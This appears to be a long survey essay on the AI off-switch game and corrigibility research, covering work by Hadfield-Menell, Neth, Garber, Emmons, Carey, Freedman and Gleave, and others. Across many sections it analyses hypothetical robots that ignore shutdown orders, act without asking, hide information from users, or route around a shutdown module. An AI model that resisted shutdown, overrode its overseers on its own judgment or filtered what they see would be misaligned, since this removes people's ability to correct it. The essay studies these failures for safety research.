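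The indifference approach requires less of designers than the off-switch theorem does, because the agent will still obey the button if its normal utility function is wrong. The theorem applies only to a machine whose payoff is already the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine "a difficult open problem" and proposes a method meant to work with any goal.

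Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected uncertainty about the utility function before the off-switch game was published. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and assume they can stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. In off-switch game terms, people would press the switch on the basis of one U while the machine maximised another. The example doesn't refute Theorem 1, which assumes that the two are the same, but it shows that uncertainty can't replace that assumption.

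### What extra uncertainty costs

Designers might make a robot as uncertain as possible so that it defers to the human, but this would make it much less useful when it has to choose which action to propose. The added uncertainty would do no harm if the robot had only one action to propose and the human were rational, because the robot would wait and she would decide.

Suppose Robbie can propose only one of ten hotels. One is worth 50 to Harriet and the rest are worth −10 each. Her past bookings allow Robbie to pick the right one 80 percent of the time. If Robbie uses this evidence and waits for her approval, she gains 40 on average. A robot designed to ignore the evidence proposes a hotel at random, and she gains only 5 on average. Yet this robot has a stronger incentive to defer than Robbie does. For Robbie, G is 40 and L is 2, so the incentive is 2. For the other robot, G is 5 and L is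 9, so the incentive is 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for a designer who sells the robot to an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across the market, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her own. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat that indication as less reliable than it is. The robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as correct Bayesian updating would have left it. Beyond that point, more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the problem may be worse in complex systems.

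Russell partly answers the worry that an uncertain robot could never do anything useful. A request for coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have supposed. The robot may be quite unsure how she values everything else in the house, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves everything else as it was. He argues that leaving things alone is usually safe because the world is already roughly the way people's choices have made it. This works well for fetching coffee but less well for tasks whose purpose is to change many things at once.

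### Deference as a kind of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative value. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of that theorem in 1967. In the hotel example, the information is whether Harriet says yes or no. After a yes, the booking is worth 30 on average, and Robbie would book. After a no, it is worth −20, and Robbie would do nothing. Hearing her answer and then choosing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, the same as waiting, so the incentive of 8 is the value of her answer.

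Deferring to Harriet is equivalent to learning what she knows only if she does what Robbie would have done with the same information. When Robbie defers, it gives her the final choice, which it would keep if it only learned the information. This makes no difference if Harriet is perfectly rational.

### Machines that would rather not know

Neth questions whether a machine will value information and whether valuing it would lead it to defer. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly on what it learns. If either assumption fails, it can be rational to refuse free information.

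Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who developed one of them, showed that an agent following it may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can have the same aversion. Designers might want such agents, since many people are cautious in these ways and may want their machines to be too.

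Even a machine that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real machines will at best approximate it. A machine that understands it is a physical object will also know that its updating can go wrong. According to Neth, if the probability of such a failure is above zero, there is some situation in which the machine should refuse to learn.

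These limits apply to Good's theorem, but the off-switch theorem can be proved without it. Waiting yields max(U, 0), which is at least as much as acting or switching off yields for every possible U. Robbie can work this out before Harriet answers, and her decision takes effect whether or not Robbie updates on it correctly. The argument also doesn't depend on expected utility. A robot that considers only the worst case would compare a possible loss of 40 from booking with a worst result of 0 from waiting, and would not book. Under Buchak's theory, too, an agent never prefers an option to another that does at least as well in every case.

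Neth partly anticipates this reply in a note, where he distinguishes a game in which the human's decision takes effect automatically from one in which the robot receives the decision and then chooses what to do. Aversion to information is a problem only in the second game. This gives engineers a reason to prefer a switch that cuts the power, instead of a message that the machine's software has to interpret and obey.

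### Misleading answers

The other half of Neth's critique is harder to answer. Suppose there is a small probability, ε, that Harriet's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. The robot may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Waiting is no longer at least as good in every case, because sometimes she blocks a hotel she would have liked. Its value falls from G to (1 − ε)G − εL. A robot that would otherwise act keeps deferring only while

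ε < L / (G + L)

In Neth's version of the hotel example, where G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, the limit is about 1.2 percent. If the robot thinks Harriet's answers are misleading more often than that, it expects to do better by booking without asking. In Russell's original example, the limit is 8/26, or about 31 percent. A robot that is truly unsure will therefore defer even if it expects a good deal of error, but the limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. For any error rate above zero, a robot can be confident enough not to defer.

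Deferring to Harriet can be worth less than learning from her. In Neth's example, with an error rate of 2 percent, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening to her and then choosing is worth 40. A robot that listens and then chooses satisfies all of Good's assumptions and is willing to hear her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

Designers could build the robot to assume that people never mislead it. Neth doubts that this would work, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology.

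A defender of the theorem can reply that if Harriet's answers are unreliable and the robot has good grounds for confidence, overruling her is sensible because it is better for her on average. Neth grants this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But Russell turned to uncertain machines because nobody knows how to write down the right objective, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard. The robot defers to a perfect human even if its prior is badly wrong, but whether it defers to an imperfect one depends on the prior. I find no way to remove this dependence within the mathematics of the game.

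 Nothing in the payoffs restores the guarantee once the human can be wrong.

Neth's most alarming case comes from *Human Compatible*. A robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is confident that people would approve but slightly doubts that their answers would reflect what they want, so it goes ahead without asking. High stakes alone don't produce this result. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that its plan is worth 100 and gives a 1 percent chance to a harm of 5,000. Then G is 99 and L is 50, and the robot keeps deferring until it thinks people's answers are wrong about a third of the time. If it thinks the worst possible harm is only 50, L falls to 0.5, and it stops deferring once it thinks about half a percent of answers are wrong. The robot is dangerous when its prior underestimates how bad its mistake could be.

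One response is to make deference an explicit priority instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order and puts deference above the ordinary task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Such an agent waits even where one that only maximised expected reward would not. The paper acknowledges that an agent can stay responsive to people without producing a good outcome for them, and can produce a good expected outcome without staying responsive. Theorem 1 guarantees both only because it assumes that the human never makes a mistake.

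### What is proved and what is not

Theorem 1 proves that a machine with the human's payoff does best by letting her approve or stop its action, if she knows whether the action is good for her and the machine thinks it might be either good or bad. The proof also relies on the following features of the game:

- There is only one decision. The robot can't use today's answer to plan for tomorrow, or influence what Harriet will want later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work.
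- Waiting is free. Robbie would stop asking if the delay cost more than 8 in Russell's example, or more than 0.5 in Neth's. Asking must also leave Harriet's preferences as they were.
- The switch works and the proposal is honest. The robot has no move that lets it misdescribe the hotel, put pressure on Harriet or ignore her after promising to wait. The theorem shows that it wouldn't want to disable the switch, but not that the switch would stop a machine that did.
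- Harriet has a single, settled preference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that earlier versions of the game give the human one utility function. If she cares about both comfort and thrift and can't weigh one against the other, there may be no fact about whether U is positive.
- Her choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

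## When the human errs, lacks information or is costly to ask

Theorem 1 shows that a machine has a reason to defer to a human who always knows whether an action is good for her. Real people make mistakes, know less than their machines about some things, and have other uses for their time. To see how much each limitation matters, suppose that the machine's model is still correct, meaning that the machine has the right prior and knows how often people err and what they can see.

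The human is then still guaranteed to be at least as well off, on average, as she would be with the robot switched off. But the robot may no longer defer to her, and the guarantee may no longer hold in every individual case.

### A human who sometimes presses the wrong button

Suppose Robbie is considering an action that is worth 10 to Harriet with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting for her decision is worth 9(1 − e) − e, or 9 − 10e. Robbie therefore waits only if Harriet's error rate is below 10 percent, which is the chance that Robbie is wrong to act. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, Robbie waits only if Harriet is less likely to be wrong than it is.

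People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. She wrongly refuses an action worth β about 27 percent of the time, and an action worth five times β less than 1 percent of the time. At β = 0 she makes no errors, and as β grows her choices get closer to random.

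Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait for such a human when its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that Harriet overrules what Robbie would have done alone. |μ| × Pr(C) is Robbie's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The slope π′(U) measures how quickly her chance of approving the action rises as the action gets better. Multiplying this slope by σ² gives the value of the information in her choice, which is larger when Robbie is less sure how good the action is.

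The condition for waiting reduces to a simple limit. Suppose μ is positive, and compare an action worth some amount a with one worth −a. Robbie's belief makes the good action exp(2aμ/σ²) times as likely as the bad one, while Harriet is exp(a/β) times as likely to stop the bad one as the good one. Waiting pays if her factor is the larger, and this is true for every a at once when

β < σ² / (2|μ|).

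If Robbie's belief about the action's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, he keeps waiting for Harriet's decision as long as she would wrongly refuse an action worth 10 no more than 38 percent of the time. That limit falls to 12 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and to 0.03 percent with a standard deviation of 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

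### Mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals

Wängberg and colleagues allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes, not just those given by the bell curve and the error formula. They treat a mistaken human as a rational player whose payoffs have the opposite sign, so the robot doesn't know whether it faces a partner or an opponent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls this description counterintuitive. The arithmetic is the same, though, because Harriet has only two options and any mistake means choosing the worse one.

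In terms of the expected gain G and the expected loss L, waiting is better than acting when

(chance she stops a bad action) × L > (chance she stops a good action) × G.

(The theorem as printed uses the wrong probability in one place, but the last line of its proof has the right one.)

In the example above, G is 9 and L is 1. A careless Harriet who approves every good action and catches only one bad action in five makes waiting worth 8.2, so Robbie waits. A cautious Harriet who catches every bad action but also refuses 12 percent of the good ones makes waiting worth 7.92, so Robbie acts without her. This is awkward for oversight, because people supervising a dangerous machine should probably err towards refusing.

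### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a long series of orders from the same person and can follow or ignore each one. The person's preferences stay fixed, and one round does not affect the next. They define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it can expect compared with a robot that follows every order.

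"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, the robot does better by using her orders as evidence of her preferences and acting on its average estimate of them. It never expects to do worse in any round than it would by obeying, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

In the earlier drinks example, suppose the owner orders her favourite on 90 percent of mornings and the other drink by mistake on the rest. A robot that at first considers either drink equally likely to be her favourite hears three orders for coffee and then one for tea. The odds that she prefers coffee are now 81 to 1, so it brings coffee despite her last order. If her favourite is worth 10 points and the other drink 2, an obedient robot scores 9.2 on average, while one that has learned her taste scores 10.

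If she made mistakes on 30 percent of mornings, the obedient robot would earn only 7.6, so the eventual advantage of ignoring her mistakes would be 2.4 instead of 0.8. The robot would also take longer to learn, since each order would be weaker evidence. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a less rational human made the robot's eventual advantage larger but slower to reach.

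Each order reduces the uncertainty that makes the robot defer to a mistaken human. As its estimate becomes accurate, the robot comes to obey only correct orders, so this deference is temporary.

Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but to "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. A robot can do this by acting on the preferences that would make the human's orders most probable, ignoring its prior. They prove that if the human is noisily rational and the size of the robot's estimate of her preferences is suitably limited, such a robot follows her first order whenever some possible preferences would justify it. The theoretically optimal robot might refuse the same order because of its prior.

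### A machine that knows something the human does not

A machine may have reason to decide without asking even when the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) assume a perfectly rational human and no penalty for asking, but let each player see only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, a human wants a machine to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The machine has a piece of code that does the job, and knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

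| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The average payoff is 1.

The machine can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The best machine therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though it has the same payoff as she does and she makes no errors of reasoning.

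Full deference doesn't protect her in every case either. Legacy code still runs on version 2.0, and she loses 1, whether the machine always asks or asks only about modern code. The result also doesn't depend on her inferring anything from the machine's decision to ask. If she ignored when it asked, she would make the same choices here, and the machine's best reply would be the same.

Garber and colleagues extend Theorem 1 by proving that always asking is still optimal if the human observes everything relevant that the machine observes, even when neither sees the whole situation. If instead the machine observes everything relevant that the human observes, it loses nothing by never asking.

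Between these extremes, better information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the machine defer less. One variant of the file game has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human can see only the first digit, the machine always asks and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the optimal machine asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

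One remedy is for the machine to tell her what it knows. In the original file game, a single message, "legacy" or "modern", would let her make every decision and raise the average to 2. More generally, always deferring is optimal if the machine can report its entire observation.

A limited channel gives no such assurance. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a machine goes from always asking to almost never asking when one message is added to its vocabulary. How common such games are in practice is an open question. But the limited channel is the more realistic case, because a machine that reads far more than any person could will usually have to summarise.

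### Hiding information for the human's benefit

A machine can also leave the decision to the human but change what she sees when she makes it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study when a machine that shares her payoff would do this. They define an action as interfering with observation if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff but given her more information.

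In one example, a human lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Some won't work with her other software. The machine knows which, but it can tell her only by removing entries from the list. It removes the incompatible versions, so she can safely install any that are left. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies requires this kind of interference.

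This appears to contradict the theorem that free information never has negative value. They resolve the conflict by looking at the machine's whole policy instead of a single action. If the human knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the machine's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. The machine also doesn't need to interfere with single observations if it has no private information or can send messages freely.

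These results assume that the human knows the machine's policy and responds to it as well as possible. When she doesn't, the machine may have other reasons to interfere:

- It may want to learn her preferences. Suppose it will later choose between two types of computer for her, but today she is choosing between two computers of the same type. By mislabelling one of them, the machine can make her choice reveal which type she prefers. She could convey this through a prearranged code, but people seldom choose computers that way. If each can freely send messages to the other, the machine has no need to mislabel anything.

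- It may want to protect her from her own errors. She has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. The manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better.

With the manual, a noisily rational human with β = 1 chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. The summary helps because this modelled human takes more care when she believes more is at stake, and the summary leaves out the fact that the stakes are sometimes low. The gain is small and depends on the formula used for human error, which the paper did not test on people.

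Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of one feature that the human could see and another that the machine could sometimes see. The machine could hide products from her. When it had no private information, hiding products only reduced the payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it did best to hide. When the human chose almost at random, the machine did best by hiding four of the five, and so choosing for her, even though it had less information about the products than she did.

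Sharing the human's payoff can also lead a machine to give the human more information. In another of the paper's examples, a machine installs software on a system that does not record errors. The installation fails half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. The optimal machine turns on error recording so that the human can see whether the installation worked. By contrast, training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding its error messages.

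In all these cases the human still benefits on average, but she may lose the ability to check on the machine. Someone who discovers that a machine has been removing items from a list can't easily tell whether it did so for her sake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it.

### Preferences that do not reduce to one number

The theorems so far assume the human has a single utility function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* starts from the same assumption, but the robot learns the function from examples. The human sends the robot a set of choices she has made between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to estimate her utilities before it acts, does nothing or defers. As in the original game, uncertainty about her utilities is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer to a fallible human.

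In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Robots that also tracked the uncertainty of their estimates sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations. The paper concludes that designers should avoid models that give predictions without a measure of uncertainty.

In December 2025, the same three researchers examined conflicting desires more closely in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). The paper considers a human with a separate utility function for each desire, such as comfort and thrift. She can have no overall preference between a comfortable hotel and a cheap one without being irrational.

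The problem arises when she has to choose between the comfortable hotel and the cheap one. She might weigh comfort against thrift, with weights that vary a little from day to day, and so pick the comfortable hotel on Monday and the cheap one on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under this model, a fully rational person looks to the robot like someone who makes random errors, especially when her desires conflict. A robot that is certain of its estimate will then stop deferring to her, although she has made no mistake. They argue that the same problem affects the data used to train language models, since the people who compare responses usually have to pick one.

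They solve this by letting her say that two options are incomparable and having the robot track each utility separately. An option then *dominates* another only if it is better by the relevant standard, for example at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. They prove that no other option dominates deferring when the human is rational. They describe this as recovering the earlier results, but it is weaker than saying that deferring is best.

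Suppose a hotel will give Harriet 10 points of comfort and, with equal probability, either 5 or −20 points of thrift. She approves only if the hotel is better on both counts, so asking her yields an average of 5 for comfort and 2.5 for thrift. Booking without asking yields an average of 10 for comfort and −7.5 for thrift. Neither option dominates the other, so under the theorem Robbie may ask but has no decisive reason to. "Better off on average" has no single meaning here unless somebody decides how much comfort is worth in money.

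### The price of a question

If asking costs c, the value of waiting in the two-outcome example falls to 9 − 10e − c. If c is 0.5, Robbie waits only if Harriet's error rate, e, is below 5 percent. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main off-switch results require free human feedback.

When a decision must be made quickly, asking a human can cause errors as well as delay. Wängberg and colleagues give the example of stock trades made in milliseconds, where no person can process the data in time to decide well. The robot then has reason to act alone, both because the human's answer will arrive late and because it is more likely to be wrong.

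The signalling paper advises people who value their off switch not to penalise the machine for sending messages. A designer could follow this advice by leaving the burden of interruptions out of the machine's payoff. If interruptions do bother Harriet, however, the machine's payoff no longer quite matches hers, and she gives up some benefit to get more deference.

### More than one human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to the off-switch game for future work, and Emmons and colleagues did the same in their work on observation interference. The arithmetic for one human still shows part of the difficulty. Suppose Robbie serves a couple and maximises the sum of their utilities, but only Harriet has the switch, and she considers only her own utility. The action is worth 10 or −10 to the couple, with the same probabilities as before.

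A conflict of interest has the same effect on Robbie's deference as an error rate. Harriet knows exactly what she wants, but her choice is wrong by Robbie's standard whenever her interest conflicts with the couple's total. If this happens in more than 10 percent of cases, whether the action is good or bad for the couple, Robbie does better by acting without asking.

The guarantee about averages also becomes less reassuring, because total utility can rise while one of the two people loses. Keeping their utilities separate, as Benavoli and colleagues do for one person's conflicting desires, would reveal such a loss but would not determine how much one person should give up for the other.

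### Being beneficial and being corrigible

A defender of assistance games can accept most of these results but deny that they are failures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot with precise knowledge of what the human wants should take steps to prevent her from choosing badly. Milli and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. In the two-outcome example, if Harriet errs 20 percent of the time, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so forcing Robbie to wait would leave her worse off by 1 on average.

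This defence is sound if the model is correct, but it shows only that the machine is beneficial. A machine can be beneficial without being corrigible, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. The file-deletion machine, for example, is beneficial but does not always let the human decide. Conversely, a car that stopped whenever a toddler pressed a button would accept correction but might leave the child stranded on a motorway.

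Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should mind a machine that avoids shutdown if doing so maximises the human's payoff. They answer that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she wants, which would give her a reason to stop the machine that its calculation doesn't include. Corrigibility is a kind of insurance against such errors, so it has no value as insurance in a game that assumes the machine's model is correct.

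A small change to the example shows what the insurance could be worth. Suppose the action is good only 70 percent of the time, but Robbie still believes the figure is 90 percent. If Harriet errs 20 percent of the time, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5. Robbie still calculates 8 for acting and 7 for waiting, and therefore acts.

Benavoli and colleagues would therefore separate obedience to a shutdown instruction from the calculation of benefit. A fixed bonus for obeying doesn't work well, because a long enough list of tasks will be worth more than the bonus. With a bonus of 100, a machine with eleven tasks left, each worth 10, does better by ignoring the instruction. An infinite bonus would make every option that includes it equally valuable, so the machine could no longer choose between tasks. They instead propose a strict ranking, in which the machine first compares options by whether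 they comply with the human's current instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly ranks deference above the task.

Such a machine obeys even when it is sure that the human is wrong, so its obedience doesn't depend on how uncertain it is. It also gives up any benefit of disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues assume that shutdown is simple enough for people to understand and that something can safely take over afterwards, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot is switched off, but neither condition holds for the toddler in the car.

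## When the machine's model of human preferences is wrong

A machine in an assistance game learns what its owner wants by using two things its designers supply: a prior over her possible preferences, and a model of how a person with each preference would behave. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P₀(θ)

In most of the examples so far, the machine has had the right version of both. If either is wrong, more evidence can make the machine more confident without making it more accurate.

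An owner wants cocoa, but her robot's prior allows only coffee or tea, with equal probability. The robot assumes that people choose their favourite on 90 percent of mornings. Since only coffee and tea are on offer, she takes tea on 60 mornings out of 100 and coffee on 40. Each tea multiplies the odds in favour of tea by nine and each coffee divides them by nine, so the odds end up at 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1. The robot is now practically certain that tea is her favourite, which is false. If she pushes the tea away, the robot can interpret this only as a mistake under its model. It sees almost no chance that bringing tea is wrong, so it has almost no incentive to ask.

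The theorems rule out a wrong model of human preferences by assumption. For example, Milli and colleagues' proof that a robot can learn when to disobey requires a prior that gives the true preference some probability. They warn that a real robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong.

### A sign error that no instruction can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one programming mistake can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 90 percent chance that the robot has the correct formula and a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, which makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54.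 The robot's model doesn't include the possibility that its formula is wrong.

A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because even its lowest estimate of that action's value, 2, is higher than the 1 it expects from the alternative. Telling it clearly that θ is 1 doesn't help, because if it believes the human, its estimate rises from 28 to 54. The sign error and the bad value of θ occur together 5 percent of the time, and the human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the total is −1.05, so she would be better off without the robot. With these payoffs, the robot does harm on average once the chance of a sign error is above about 6 percent.

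Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot has started the risky action doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem. The theorem requires the robot to think its action might be bad, but the faulty robot has ruled that out.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now do well by ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if another route to the risky action's outcome bypasses the state in which the shutdown order works, the faulty robot takes that route to avoid receiving the order. The −2.5 returns, and the game's value is again negative.

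Changing the robot's rewards does not reliably solve this. Soares and colleagues found that a large reward for shutdown gives even a working robot a reason to shut itself down. A simple version of the indifference approach works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward even slightly. But if the robot could use the button's parts or computing resources for something else, that small gain is enough to make it avoid the button.

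The robot in Carey's example is arguably too certain of its formula. If its prior gave the plus sign a 10 percent probability, it would value the risky action at −18.8 before hearing from the human. An order to shut down would then be strong evidence that the minus sign is correct and θ is 1, so the robot would obey. A designer who thought of this error could therefore fix it, but people want an off switch mainly for errors that nobody has thought of. Carey argues that the theorem would cover those errors only if the machine were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

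Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify rigorously. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior and reward function are wrong. Verifying the module would mean proving properties of its code, as was done for seL4. The incentives are harder to verify because they depend on the part of the machine that may be faulty. Carey still considers it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

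### Missing reasons and failed checks

A less dramatic error is to leave out something the human cares about. Suppose Robbie's model of Harriet includes only the price and location of a hotel, but she also cares about noise. When she turns down a cheap, central hotel beside a nightclub, no weighting of price and location can justify her choice, so Robbie treats it as a mistake. If his model instead includes several features that don't matter to her, one of them will often seem to explain her refusal, so he will respect it.

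Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots lacking relevant features obeyed less than they should have, while robots with extra features obeyed more. The robots with extra features still did better for the human than a robot that followed every order, but those with missing features could do worse. Milli and colleagues recommend making the robot's model too complex rather than too simple, so that any error favours obedience.

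The result about first orders also gives a robot a way to notice that its model is wrong. If a robot that acts on the preferences that best explain its orders would refuse the first one, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. This warning sign is useful even when nobody knows what is missing.

In another version of this check, the robot follows orders for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey gives an example in which the check fails because the robot's software treats two different actions, one good and one harmful, as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions all count as correct, and after the trial it performs the harmful one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores the off switch indefinitely.

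### A hundred rounds instead of one

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the off-switch game. It examines human error, the burden of asking the human, and games with more than one decision. Having more than one decision matters even if the human is perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. Robbie proposes a hotel in the first round, and Harriet tells him to switch off. He correctly infers that she doesn't want this hotel. In the original game he would have nothing left to do, but now he has 99 rounds in which he might find a hotel she likes. He does better by skipping the round and proposing another hotel than by switching off, so he ignores the order.

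Robbie can have reason to ignore "off" because Harriet has to use it to mean both "not this one" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave restore deference by adding a third answer, "wait", which Harriet can give if a better proposal might follow. She can then save "off" for when none will, and Robbie has no reason to ignore it. This works only while Robbie believes that she can tell the two situations apart, and she would find that hard if she had to judge a plan a hundred steps long. Asking her to approve each small step makes the judgments easier but interrupts her more often. Freedman and Gleave imagine an assistant that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion.

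The disobedient robots in the paper mostly pause or ask about something else, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human rejected. So a machine might fail to be strictly corrigible and still avoid catastrophe. The paper doesn't conclude that assistance games are useless.

Whether it fails this gently depends on its model. In a comment below the post, Gleave describes a robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. Asking for chocolate will not change its mind, because it may decide that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Another commenter argues that human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people are irrational, and that the serious trouble comes when the robot gets this wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the same two conditions for deference: well-founded uncertainty about the objective and a correct model of the humans who supply it.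 It calls them the design target of corrigibility research.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't learn both how people err and what they want just by watching them, even if it already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and lapses. The machine sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer R from it. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

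For an owner who makes herself coffee, the possible explanations include these:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues what she wants, with ordinary lapses | Coffee | Bring coffee |
| Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything at all |
| Always gets exactly what she wants | To act exactly as she does, lapses included | Help her repeat her mistakes |
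| Pursues the opposite of what she wants | To avoid coffee | Take the coffee away |

All four predict the same behaviour, so no further observation can distinguish them. Bayesian updating doesn't help either. Suppose she picks coffee on 90 mornings out of 100. A coffee lover who errs 10 percent of the time is exactly as likely to do this as a tea lover who errs 90 percent of the time. If the prior treats those two people as equally likely, they will remain equally likely however many more mornings the machine observes.

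When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the backwards explanation in the last row is about as simple as the first, since the program needs only a few extra characters to reverse both the planner and the reward. The two explanations in the middle are also simple, because a short program can build them directly from the behaviour.

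They argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than these because it has to contain a judgment about which actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the bids doesn't show how much of each bid was a mistake.

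This last step is a conjecture, and it is open to an objection by analogy with physics. Given the history of the universe, one could easily "explain" it with an empty initial state and a law that lists every event, yet people still trust simplicity as a guide to the real laws. Similarly, the sensible account of a person might be the shortest program that generates her behaviour, in which case explanations constructed from the behaviour would be no simpler.

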